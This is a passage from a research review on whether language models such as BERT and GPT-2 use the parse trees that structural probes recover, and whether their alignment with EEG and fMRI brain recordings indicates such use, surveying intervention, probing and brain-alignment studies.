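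The most direct approach is to measure the two probabilities. Researchers would intervene on many parts of a network to find which ones matter to its output, then check whether those parts match the brain more often than the others. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did something close to this with attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine which earlier words to draw information from. People and 17 language models completed abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The people worked with pictures while the researchers recorded EEG, and the models worked with words or symbols.

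The researchers gave each head two scores. The brain score was the rank correlation between the head's RDM for the eight patterns and an RDM from frontal EEG. The second score estimated how much copying the head's output into a prompt with a scrambled pattern raised the probability of the right answer. The two scores would correlate if important heads tended to resemble the brain, but their average correlation across the 17 models was only 0.017, and the highest in any model was 0.077.

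Pinier and colleagues also removed heads in order of each score and compared the damage with that from removing the same number at random. Removing the heads with the highest brain scores did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain score was of some use. The extra loss peaked at an average of 12.8 percentage points, when 24.5% of heads had been removed. When they removed the heads ranked most important by the second score, the extra loss was 42.6 points after only 12.5% of heads.

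In one model, the researchers found that a group of the heads most similar to the brain attended to the odd item in a pattern, such as the lone B. Such heads appeared in all 17 models and attended to the same items that people looked at, but removing them did less damage on average than removing random heads. They are the closest counterpart in a real language model to the unused number d.

The study doesn't answer the question for parse depth. The task involved no grammar, the heads' outputs didn't pass through a probe, and eight patterns give only 28 pairs for RSA. Removing one head may also have little effect if other heads can do the same job. But the result does suggest that a match with the brain can be about equally likely whether or not the network uses the representation being compared.

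Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, reached the more favourable conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. They trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict fMRI recordings badly while still predicting words well. Control versions went through the same training with the brain images in shuffled order. On more than 200 linguistic datasets, the versions that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall than the controls. The gap looked largest for meaning and syntax, but when averaged across models it wasn't statistically significant for any single area of language.

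However, they measured competence by how well classifiers could recover linguistic properties from the hidden states. By that measure, training that reduced the match with the brain also made grammar and meaning less decodable. This is good evidence that the hidden states carry linguistic information together with the information that matches the brain, but it isn't evidence that the models had been using that information to predict words. The researchers compared only pairs of models whose word prediction did not differ significantly, so these models lost part of their match with the brain, and some decodable grammar, without becoming detectably worse at predicting words.

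## Does the network's own output depend on the structure a probe recovers?

Researchers test directly whether a network uses a parse by altering its hidden states until the probe gives a different tree for the same words, then checking whether the network's predictions change to fit that tree. These interventions give fairly good evidence that some language models use sentence structure when they predict words. The evidence is weaker for parse depth, the measure that Lyu and colleagues compared with brain recordings.

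### Running a probe in reverse

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, let a trained probe determine how to alter the states. When researchers train a probe, they keep the hidden states fixed and adjust the probe. Here they kept the probe fixed, chose the tree they wanted it to give, and adjusted the states in small steps that reduced its error:

```
new state = old state − step size × gradient of the probe's error at the old state
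```

The gradient points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so each step moves the state the opposite way.

In the toy network used earlier to explain the structural probe, "found" had the state (0.5, 0.5) after "in the park", and the probe gave it a depth of 1.25. If we want a depth of 2, the error is 0.75 and its gradient is (−2, −3). One step of size 0.05 moves the state to (0.6, 0.65), where the probe gives a depth of 1.985. The later layers then continue from this new state. In the real experiments, the steps continued until the error had not improved for 5,000 steps in a row.

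One of the test sentences was "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", with one word blanked out. If the woman saw both of them fall, the missing word is "were". If she saw the boy, and the dog fell, it is "was". In Universal Dependencies, the two readings differ in both distance and depth:

| | Reading with "were" | Reading with "was" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance "boy" to "dog" | 1 | 3 |
| Distance "dog" to "falling" | 2 | 1 |
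| Depth of "boy" | 2 | 1 |
| Depth of "dog" | 3 | 2 |

If BERT uses the tree to fill the blank, moving the states towards the first tree should make "were" more likely, and moving them towards the second should make "was" more likely. The visible words are the same in both cases. Both alterations disturb the states, so comparing them also helps to rule out general damage as the cause of a change in the output.

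Erasure, an older kind of intervention, removes the information instead of changing it. Setting *d* to 0 in the previous section's toy network was an erasure. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues suppressed the features of the hidden states that a probe relied on. Tucker and colleagues point out that erasure can show whether a network uses some information, but gives little insight into how. A network without any trace of the tree might do worse at filling the blank, but this wouldn't tell us that it had been using the tree to choose "were" for one reading and "was" for the other.

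### Distance changed BERT's predictions, but depth did not

Tucker and colleagues tested 243 sentences like the one about the falling dog, and 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". In the second type, filling the blank with an adverb such as "immediately" makes the vet the one who ran, while "she" makes the vet the one the dog scratched. They trained distance and depth probes on every layer of a version of BERT-large. Some probes were linear, like the original structural probe, and others were small neural networks with two or three layers.

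Altering the model's states with the distance probes changed its predictions. When the researchers used the three-layer probe to alter any layer from 4 to 21, the tree for "were" made plural verbs more likely than the tree for "was" did. The tree for "were" also made plural verbs more likely than they were with unaltered states, in layers 6 to 14 among others. In the sentences about the vet, the two trees had different effects on the probability of adverbs in layers 5 to 19. The linear distance probe had similar but weaker effects.

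The depth probes produced no consistent change in the predictions, even when they were non-linear. All the probes had recovered syntax from the hidden states accurately, so their accuracy did not indicate which ones would change the predictions consistently.

The researchers measured how BERT divided probability among a few candidate words, such as "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as" for the first type of sentence. BERT assigns probabilities to more than 30,000 words, so the results show how the candidates' relative probabilities shifted, but not how likely any of them was overall.

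The depth result seems to count against taking a match between BERT's depths and the brain as a sign that BERT uses those depths, but it comes from a study whose model and input differ from those in the listening study. The networks in the two studies are the same size, and the layers that responded to changes in distance include layers 12 to 16, which Lyu and colleagues used. However, Tucker and colleagues used a version of BERT-large trained with whole-word masking, in which all the pieces of a word are hidden together, and they gave it complete sentences with a blank instead of growing fragments.

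On the "was" reading, "dog" has depth 2, so its depth would fit a link to "woman", "boy" or "falling", which all have depth 1. Knowing every word's depth therefore isn't enough to determine the tree, but knowing the distance between every pair of words is. More importantly, the sentences differ in how much the depths change between readings. In the sentences about the vet, the main change is that "vet" moves by one step, whereas in "The dog found in the park", "found" moves by two. BERT might use that larger difference even if it ignores the smaller ones in the other sentences.

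### When the probe changes the wrong copy

A null result can also come from the method. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could happen if a hidden state contains the same information twice. Suppose the state of "found" is (0, 0), with its depth stored in both places. The network's later layers use the first number, but the probe happens to use the second. If we edit the state until the probe outputs a depth of 2, the state becomes (0, 2). The first number hasn't changed, so the network's output doesn't change either, and we would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use depth.

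They found signs of such duplication in BERT-base, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They estimated how much information, in nats, each half of a layer-4 state contains about a word's depth. The first half contained 2.2 nats and the second 2.6, but the whole state contained only 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been 4.8. These estimates may be too high, because 2.7 nats is the information needed to pick out one of about 15 equally common depths, and depths in newspaper sentences probably vary less than that. Still, each half seems to contain most of the state's information about depth.

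To fix this, they blanked out a random part of the state at each training step, so that the probe had to learn to use every copy. They call the resulting probes *dropout probes*. Without dropout, changes guided by depth had little or no effect on BERT-base's choice between singular and plural verbs, as in the earlier study. With 40% dropout, the effect was much larger and in the expected direction. Dropout made the probes slightly less accurate, so better parsing does not explain the improvement.

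This revises the 2021 result, but it doesn't establish that BERT uses the depths in the listening study:

| | Lyu and colleagues | Tucker and colleagues, 2021 | Tucker and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT-large | BERT-large, whole-word masking | BERT-base |
| Depth probe | Linear | Linear and non-linear | Non-linear, with and without dropout |
| Input | Growing fragments | Sentences with a blank | Sentences with a blank |
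| What is ambiguous | Whether the first verb is the main verb | Which verb a noun belongs to | Which verb a noun belongs to |
| Did changing depth change the output? | Not tested | Not consistently | Yes, with dropout |

Changes guided by a dropout probe also spread over more of the hidden state, which makes them more likely to alter something besides depth. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's experiments with invented words suggest that structural probes rely partly on meaning, so a change guided by such a probe may alter meaning too.

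The question-answering results are another reason to be careful with null results. In 2021, changing the parse had no consistent effect on a BERT model trained further to answer questions. The later study used dropout probes and found an effect on prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The researchers also wrote 288 harder prompts. One of them asked which thing was green after the sentence "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green". The model's scores on these prompts rose when the researchers moved its states towards the correct tree. This improvement is harder to attribute to damage from the intervention than a change in a preference would be.

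They found no effect from altering the states of two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The predicted probabilities never moved by more than 1%. But these models judged that the second sentence followed in every prompt of the main test, with or without the alteration, so this test was unlikely to reveal any effect that existed.

Relative clauses are closer to the ambiguity in the listening study, because on the passive reading of "The dog found in the park", "found" begins a relative clause with "that was" left out. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed how BERT's hidden states encoded relative clauses while trying to leave everything else in them intact. BERT models of several sizes then changed their predictions about verb agreement as English grammar requires.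 In "The dog that the cats chase", for example, a verb inside the clause must agree with "cats", while a verb after it must agree with "dog". Interventions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on others, which suggests that BERT has a fairly general representation of these clauses.

This is good evidence that BERT uses something closely related to the passive reading. But a word in a relative clause can be at almost any depth, so BERT could use clause boundaries without using the depth that a probe recovers.

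### Unfinished sentences in GPT-2

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) first applied the ordinary distance probe to the states of GPT-2, a left-to-right model, on sentences that begin "Even though the band left the party". At that point, the tree links "party" to "left", as if the band had left the party. If the next word is "went", the probe places it closer to "party" than "left" is, so the minimum spanning tree drops the old link and connects "party" to "went". GPT-2's states can therefore support a revised tree without any earlier state changing.

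The researchers used the steps of a parser to represent incomplete trees. The parser holds partial trees in a stack, and at each step it either links the top two trees in one of two directions or takes in the next word. The researchers trained several probes to predict these actions from GPT-2's states.

The *geometric probe* builds directly on the structural probe. The further apart it places the top two trees on the stack, the more likely it is to take in another word. It determines the direction of a link by comparing depths. Another probe replaces this geometry with a small neural network, and a third doesn't use the stack.

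They then changed GPT-2's states to favour one parse or the other. When the small neural network guided these changes, the continuations changed as predicted in several layers of both GPT-2 models they tested. The effect was largest in layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations such as "went on" became about eight times as likely when the researchers favoured the matching parse. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but that would be about twentyfold; an eightfold increase is 3 bits.) The researchers acknowledge that the effects are small in absolute terms. The probe also affected continuations that fit both parses or neither, and these effects were harder to interpret.

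The geometric probe did not steer GPT-2 in the expected way, even though the researchers used dropout here too. This experiment comes closest to testing whether a left-to-right model uses the distances and depths that a structural probe recovers. The geometric probe also parsed worse than the neural network, so it may have failed because it makes strong assumptions about how GPT-2 arranges a parse. Even so, the evidence that a model uses depth still comes mainly from non-linear dropout probes in BERT-base, whereas the depths that Lyu and colleagues compared with the brain came from a linear probe.

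### Starting from the network instead of a parser

Hanna and Mueller object that the parser actions in the GPT-2 study assume a mechanism that a language model probably lacks. They started instead from the network's own activations and broke them down with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given word. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

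They studied Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model, and repeated the work on Google's larger Gemma-2-2b. One type of test sentence began "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, "the bill" is the object of "signed", but if "was" comes next, it is the subject of a new clause. Another type began "The guitarist knew the song". If a full stop comes next, "the song" is the object of "knew", but if "was" comes next, it is the subject of a clause that says what the guitarist knew. For each type, they estimated how much switching off each feature would change the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations.

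In Pythia-70m, they selected 65 features for the first type and 155 for the second. Many in the early layers only detected particular words, such as "the", and some had no clear interpretation. Some features in later layers were active on subjects, on objects, or at the ends of subordinate clauses.

They tested these labels by intervening on the features. For the sentence about the politician, they switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end of the clause back to "signed". This reversed the model's preference, making "was" more likely than a comma. Opposite changes reversed the preference in sentences like the one about the guitarist. Changing equal numbers of random features had no effect. The same interventions worked on a larger set of almost 16,000 sentences, most of which had not been used to choose the features.

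The reversal in Gemma-2-2b is less impressive for the sentences about the guitarist. The probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while the probability of "was" fell to about a billionth. The full stop became more likely than "was", but other words had nearly all the probability. Hanna and Mueller suggest that some of these words had become more likely than either.

When Pythia-70m processed ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at once, with more than half of the features for each reading active on average. Parser-action probes like those from the GPT-2 study also gave both readings some probability. These results make it more plausible that a structural probe's intermediate depths reflect a real mixture of readings, although BERT may handle ambiguity differently.

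The researchers also compared the features that determined their probe's output with those that determined the network's own predictions. In layers 3 and 4, where many features concern syntax, 35% to 45% of the features important for the network's predictions were also among the most important for the probe. By chance, the overlap would have been close to zero. This is the most direct evidence here that a syntactic probe and a network's output depend on some of the same information. But the probe predicted parser actions, and we don't know whether the overlap would be as large for a depth probe.

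The features do not come close to explaining the network's whole preference. Hanna and Mueller measured this with *faithfulness*, which compares a network that keeps only the selected features (plus those in the first layers) with the full network:

```
faithfulness = (preference with selected features − preference with no features)
               / (preference of full network − preference with no features)
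```

A score of 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full preference.

| | "The guitarist knew the song" | "After the politician signed the bill" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.20 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The score of 3.48 means that the selected features produced a difference more than three times as large as the full network's. The selection probably left out many features that have the opposite effect. Getting close to 1 would take hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand. The interventions still show that the chosen features affect the output, but much of the computation remains unexplained.

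The main analyses also leave out the ambiguity that matters most for the listening study. The original data included 24 sentences like "The woman brought the mail", where "brought" can be the main verb or, like "found", the start of a relative clause. When Hanna and Mueller made the relative-clause reading certain, Pythia-70m gave low probabilities to both "was" and a full stop. The most likely next word was "to", which fits either reading. They dropped these sentences because they had no good measure of which reading the model's output favored.

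The sentences reappear only in an appendix, where Gemma-2-2b answers questions about what happened in each sentence. It got 73.0% right on this type, and switching off features linked to the ambiguity left the score at 73.0% or lowered it to 70.9%, depending on the features. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the structure, because it barely relied on its syntactic features to answer questions about the other types either. The features behind its answers barely overlapped with those behind its next-word predictions. A network may therefore use a structure for one task but not another, so it's important to specify which output depends on it.

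### Do models with clearer parse trees have better grammar?

If networks use the trees that probes recover, we might expect networks with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a structural probe and two other syntactic probes on each model. Then they measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in nearly identical pairs, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The pairs came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs.

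None of the probes predicted the overall grammar score. For the structural probe, a model whose trees were 10 percentage points more accurate scored about 1.3 points higher on grammar, but the relationship was not significant (p = 0.117). Syntactic probes significantly predicted scores in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement between words like "himself" and the words they refer to. That result may be spurious, because a control probe trained on word meaning instead of syntax also significantly predicted scores in one area, irregular word forms.

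This counts against using probe accuracy to rank models, but it is weak evidence about whether any one model uses the structure. Suppose two networks rely equally on correct parse trees and make equally few grammatical mistakes, but a linear probe can recover the trees from only one of them because the other stores them nonlinearly. The networks would differ in probe accuracy despite having equally good grammar, so the comparison would find no relationship between the two measures, even though changing the trees would affect both networks' output. A positive relationship would also be ambiguous, because better models may have both more accurate trees and better grammar without one causing the other.

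Agarwal and colleagues also compared results within each model, which is more relevant. For four difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether the structural probe found the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between "keys" and "are". In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of pairs. When they compared whole trees instead, only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate on the pairs the model got right than on those it got wrong.

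A match rate near 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model are each correct. If the probe found the link in 90% of sentences and the model chose correctly in 60%, they would match in 58% of sentences even if their errors were unrelated. But if the model used these links and the probe measured them well, we would expect the two to fail on the same sentences more often than they would by chance. The result is therefore some evidence that the model doesn't use these links, that the probe doesn't measure them well, or both. The researchers did not intervene on any model, so they can't say which.

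### Evidence from behaviour alone

Researchers can also test for structure using only a model's output. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told people and ChatGPT that a man with an odd way of speaking says "she had" instead of "She had an idea", then asked what he would say instead of "We put some orders together". The single example fits many rules, such as deleting the last two words, but both people and ChatGPT tended to delete a constituent, or complete phrase. Here that would be "some orders", which leaves "We put together".

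Given a single example, a simpler network without earlier training on language did not delete constituents more often than chance. After about 50 examples, it deleted them as often as people and ChatGPT did. The researchers could rebuild a whole tree for people and for ChatGPT by combining deletions from the same sentence after many different examples.

ChatGPT's deletions varied more between languages than people's did. On sentences with the same structure and word order in English and Chinese, people deleted constituents 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, both above chance.

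Unlike probe accuracy, these results are evidence about use, because they concern what the model does. They suggest that ChatGPT's answers depend on something in the model that follows constituent boundaries. They can't identify the hidden states responsible or connect them to a probe's dependency tree. ChatGPT might also have learned from its training text which strings of words people commonly leave out, and these are often constituents. The comparison with the simpler network can't rule this out, because that network wasn't trained on such text.

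### Why a direction that a probe finds may do little

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general explanation for interventions that fail. They start from logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities for the next word. For a small change to a hidden state, the effect on the probability of a chosen set of words is approximately the product of three quantities:

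```
effect = capacity × responsiveness × alignment
```

Capacity is how unevenly the change moves the logits of the possible next words. Responsiveness depends on how much probability the chosen words already have, and is low if they are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between the change in each word's logit and whether that word is in the chosen set, so it is negative if the change mainly favours other words.

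Suppose that after "The dog found in the park", the next word is "was" with probability 0.2, a full stop with 0.5 or "and" with 0.3. We want to make "was" more likely:

| Logits raised by one unit | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Estimated effect on "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.16 |
| The full stop | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| All three words | 0 | 0.40 | Undefined | 0 |

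If "was" had started with a probability of 0.01, raising its logit would have had an estimated effect of only 0.01. A network could therefore use parse depth and still show almost no response in a sentence where the word we measure is very unlikely.

Shafran and Geva tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 50 concepts, such as trust and geographic locations. Low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the intervention could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The models' outputs were sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. The best direction for promoting a given concept also differed greatly between contexts.

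That is a problem for structural probes, which use one matrix for every sentence. A direction that recovers depth well on average may have a strong effect in some sentences and none in others. When the researchers restricted linear probes to directions that the output was sensitive to, the probes became 17% to 118% better at steering, depending on the model. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes had evidently relied partly on information that had little influence on the output. The experiments did not involve parse trees, so we don't know how large this problem is for syntax.

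Some easily decoded properties do control the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found that changing a small Qwen model along one direction switched its answers from English to Chinese, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

### How an intervention can exaggerate

Interventions can also exaggerate how much a network uses a structure. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines methods that learn which part of a hidden state to copy from one sentence into another. On CausalGym, a benchmark of mostly syntactic tasks, copying the learned part often changes the output two or three times as much as copying the entire state. Researchers might mistake this for evidence that the method has isolated the relevant structure especially well.

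Tanyel and Ayvaz show why this can be wrong with an example in which each state is two numbers. Suppose the states for two sentences differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Copying only the part of the difference that lies along a direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The increase is larger because this copy also changes the second number, which was the same in both sentences.

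Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers and its output equals the second. If we copy in a state whose first number is higher by 1 and whose second is the same, the output doesn't change. But if we copy only the part along a direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state moves by (0.5, 0.5) and the output rises by 0.5. We would then wrongly conclude that the network uses the difference in the first number. A method that searches for the largest effect tends to find such directions. When researchers trained the same method to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess effect disappeared.

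The parse experiments are less exposed to this bias, because the researchers fitted their probes to trees and not to the network's output. But a probe-guided change can still produce a state that no sentence would. In the toy network, adding "in the park" moved the state of "found" from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so both numbers rose equally. The probe-guided step then moved it along (2, 3), the direction that increased the estimated depth fastest. If the output responds, the later layers are sensitive to this artificial change, but they may not respond in the same way to differences between real sentences. Tucker and colleagues suspected a related problem in 2022, when their strongest changes with the highest dropout made question answering worse again.

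Researchers could compare probe-guided changes with the effect of copying whole states between sentences. Hanna and Mueller already have suitable sentences, because replacing "signed" with "arrived" in "After the politician signed the bill" leaves only one reading and keeps the length the same. Researchers could copy the network's state at "bill" from the "arrived" sentence into the "signed" sentence and measure how much more likely "was" becomes. The copied state would also carry some of the meaning of "arrived", so the effect wouldn't be purely syntactic. But the network would have produced that state itself, so a probe-guided change with a much larger effect would be suspect.

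## What happens to the match with the brain when the network is changed?

Some researchers have altered a network or its hidden states and then measured its match with the brain again. If the match falls when they remove a piece of information, it depended on that information or on something closely tied to it. The results seem to conflict on grammar, since BERT matched the brain better in one experiment after losing some grammatical information. These experiments all used fMRI, which is too slow to follow a sentence word by word.

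### Taking grammar out and putting it in

Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, took a BERT already trained on ordinary text and trained it for another 250 steps on scrambled text. BERT still had to fill in blanks, but word order no longer helped. The researchers then used *decoding*, which predicts the network's vector for a sentence from brain activity, on fMRI recordings of eight people who had read 384 short factual sentences. An encoding model instead predicts brain activity from the network's vector.

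When the researchers continued BERT's training on text with words shuffled across whole paragraphs, decoding improved on both measures. The predicted vectors were closer to the real ones, and the right sentence ranked higher among the 384 candidates. A structural probe trained to recover distances became less accurate, but it still did much better than a probe on word vectors that ignore context, so BERT had kept some syntactic information. In a control that continued BERT's training on ordinary text, the vectors became somewhat easier to predict, but the ranking did not change significantly.

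Abdou, González and colleagues (2021), in *Does injecting linguistic structure into language models lead to better alignment*, tried to strengthen grammar instead. They continued training BERT-large with a penalty that pushed some of its attention heads to attend to words that an annotator had linked. The links came from three annotation schemes: Universal Dependencies (UD), DM, which derives links from a sentence's logical form, and UCCA, which draws on cognitive linguistics. As a control, they trained BERT on the same text without the penalty.

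They used decoding too, on the same 384 sentences and on recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual vectors:

| BERT's further training | 384 sentences | *Harry Potter*, by word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.225 |
| UD text only | 0.277 | 0.206 |
| UD text with links | 0.286 | 0.280 |
| DM text only | 0.269 | 0.204 |
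| DM text with links | 0.280 | 0.343 |
| UCCA text only | 0.259 | 0.164 |
| UCCA text with links | 0.268 | 0.261 |

The links helped a great deal on *Harry Potter* and very little on the 384 sentences. The difference may come from averaging, because the researchers had one brain image and one averaged vector for each of the 384 sentences. When they averaged the *Harry Potter* data over sentences in the same way, the links no longer helped.

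Adding grammar in another way had the opposite effect. When Abdou and colleagues trained BERT as a parser on the UD trees, its *Harry Potter* score fell from 0.225 to 0.065 as its parses improved. The amount of grammar in the hidden states therefore can't explain the scores by itself, and each kind of training must also have changed other things about BERT.

Abdou and colleagues also tested whether BERT's output favored verbs that agree with their subjects. The three models trained with links ranked in the same order on agreement as on *Harry Potter* decoding, with DM first and UCCA last. This is weak evidence of a connection, because three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The order also matches the amount of annotated text, from about 800,000 words for DM to 140,000 for UCCA. The models ranked in the reverse order on words like "himself".

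Abdou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Toneva and Wehbe made the early layers of BERT spread their attention evenly over all words. The altered BERT improved at both predicting brain activity and performing syntactic tasks. But the experiment changed attention, not a parse, so we can't tell whether syntax connects the two improvements.

### The same change can raise one score and lower another

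Decoding and encoding can give opposite results for the same network. Suppose every sentence has a meaning score *m* and a grammar score *s*, which are unrelated and vary equally. Activity at some place in the brain is *m* + 0.5*s*. A network represents each sentence as (*m*, *s*) until further training removes *s*.

| | Network with *m* and *s* | Network with *m* only |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: variation in brain activity that the network explains | 100% | 80% |
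| Decoding: average variation in the network's numbers that the brain explains | 50% | 80% |

Encoding gets worse because the brain activity did contain some grammar. Decoding gets better because *s* was hard to recover from the brain (only 20% of its variation, compared with 80% for *m*), and the network no longer contains it. The improvement Gauthier and Levy found is therefore compatible with a brain that represents syntax. They say their results don't rule this out, and suggest that fMRI may be too slow to pick up syntactic processing or that a linear decoder may miss it.

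Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, used encoding and found that removing syntax made the match worse. They had fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to a story. To remove a property from BERT's hidden states, they fitted a vector of weights that best predicted the states from the property's label, then subtracted the prediction:

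```
new state = old state − label × weights
```

One of the six properties was tree depth, divided into three classes. In layer 6, subtracting it reduced a probe's accuracy on tree depth from 79.0% to 41.9%. Subtracting any of the six properties, which included tense and sentence length, significantly reduced brain alignment in every layer. Subtracting a random label had no significant effect. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

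This is good evidence that BERT's match with fMRI depends partly on information related to syntax. But "tree depth" here means the depth of the whole sentence's tree, not the parse depth of a word. Every word in the sentence gets the same label, so the label can't reflect a change in the reading of "found" from one word to the next.

The random control also has a weakness, because Oota and colleagues drew a new random label for every word, whereas the real label stays the same for a whole sentence. The fMRI signal responds slowly, so removing something that changes slowly may reduce alignment more than removing something that changes with every word. One random label per sentence would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that the subtraction removes anything else that correlates with the property in the story.

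The experiment fed the altered states only into the regression that predicts brain activity, not back into BERT, so it can't show whether BERT's own predictions depend on tree depth. Oota and colleagues contrast their work with a line of research in which the BERT attention heads that do better on syntactic tasks also predict activity better in several brain regions. That research has the same limitation, because it reports a correlation across heads in an unaltered network.

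Abdou and colleagues used decoding, as did Gauthier and Levy, so the direction of prediction can't explain why their results differ. But on the 384 sentences the two studies share, the best links raised the score by only 0.010, and training BERT as a parser lowered it, which fits what Gauthier and Levy found. Most of the disagreement comes from the *Harry Potter* data, where the analysis went word by word, and some of it remains unexplained.

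### Separating grammar from word prediction

A network that loses its grammar usually gets worse at predicting words, and may lose its match with the brain for that reason. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. In six models, they zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across languages. The models' correlation with fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* fell by 60.32%, and classifiers recovered tree depth less accurately.

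The damage went far beyond grammar. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so one that gave every entry in its vocabulary the same probability would score only about 150,000. Cui and colleagues also removed weights at random for comparison, but they accept that this doesn't fully rule out general damage as the explanation. They suggest another comparison, which would remove other weights until word prediction is equally bad.

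Merlin and Toneva had taken more care over this in 2022, when they compared GPT-2 on normal and scrambled text. They trained a second version of GPT-2 on other parts of the same *Harry Potter* chapter, and stopped when scrambling the input hurt word prediction about as much in that version as in the ordinary one. They then compared what scrambling did to brain alignment:

```
(tuned, normal order − tuned, scrambled) − (ordinary, normal order − ordinary, scrambled)
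```

Individual words mean the same in any order, and the loss in word prediction is about equal in both bracketed differences, so subtracting one difference from the other should cancel the effects of word meaning and word prediction. After the subtraction, some of the match with the brain remained in two regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. This held for all three sizes of GPT-2, but the eight readers varied so much that statistical significance was hard to reach. The subtraction also assumes that the match rises in proportion to word prediction, and the correlation between the two was 0.61 in this data.

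The same experiment also shows, without that assumption, that better word prediction doesn't guarantee a better match with the brain. With scrambled input, the tuned version still predicted words better than ordinary GPT-2 did with normal input, but it matched the brain less well.

Word order can matter much more than this. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations with fMRI vanish when models have no information about word positions. Gauthier and Levy's BERT kept its position information and had 250 training steps to adjust to scrambled text, which may be why its match with the brain persisted.

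### Training a network towards the brain

If the information a network shares with the brain were useful for grammar, training the network to match the brain better might improve its grammar. In their 2026 experiment, Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict fMRI recordings well. These models did better than the controls overall, and the advantage was significant for syntax and meaning. The results were mixed when they were compared with the original models, which had no extra training.

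*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) found no such benefit. Rahbar trained three sizes of Pythia to arrange 627 sentences relative to one another as the brain does. In the smallest model, similarity to the fMRI data rose from 0.10 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 is an identical arrangement. But similarity to the real data still rose to 0.31 when the model was trained on brain data shuffled so that it no longer belonged to the right sentences, so only about 0.03 of the increase was specific to the brain. On BLiMP, which tests grammar with pairs of sentences, the smallest model trained on the unshuffled brain data scored 74.5%, against 74.1% for one trained on the same text without brain data (p = 0.36). The larger models showed no significant gain either.

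Merlin and Toneva measured how decodable linguistic properties were, whereas Rahbar used BLiMP, which tests the model's own output. The controls also differed. Merlin and Toneva trained the tuned model to predict real recordings and the control to avoid predicting shuffled ones, so the two models differed in the direction of training as well as in the brain data. Rahbar's result shows how much of an apparent brain effect can come from the training alone, but the experiment produced so little brain-specific change that it is a weak test of whether brain information helps grammar.

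### Three links that no study has joined

To learn whether a match with the brain indicates that the network uses a parse, we need to recover the parse with a probe, measure how it affects the network's output, and measure how well the parse matches brain activity as the sentence unfolds. Each study does at most two of these.

| Study | Parse measure | Test of output | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
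| Gauthier and Levy | Distances from a structural probe | None | fMRI |
| Abdou and colleagues | Annotated links, added in training | Agreement, after training | fMRI |
| Oota and colleagues | One depth label per sentence | None | fMRI |
| Cui and colleagues | One depth label per sentence | Perplexity, after general damage | fMRI |
| Merlin and Toneva, 2022 | None | Word prediction, kept equal | fMRI |
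| Merlin and Toneva, 2026 | Classifiers for many properties | Word prediction, kept equal | fMRI |
| Rahbar | None | BLiMP | fMRI |
| Tucker and colleagues | Distances and depths from structural probes | Intervention on the parse | None |
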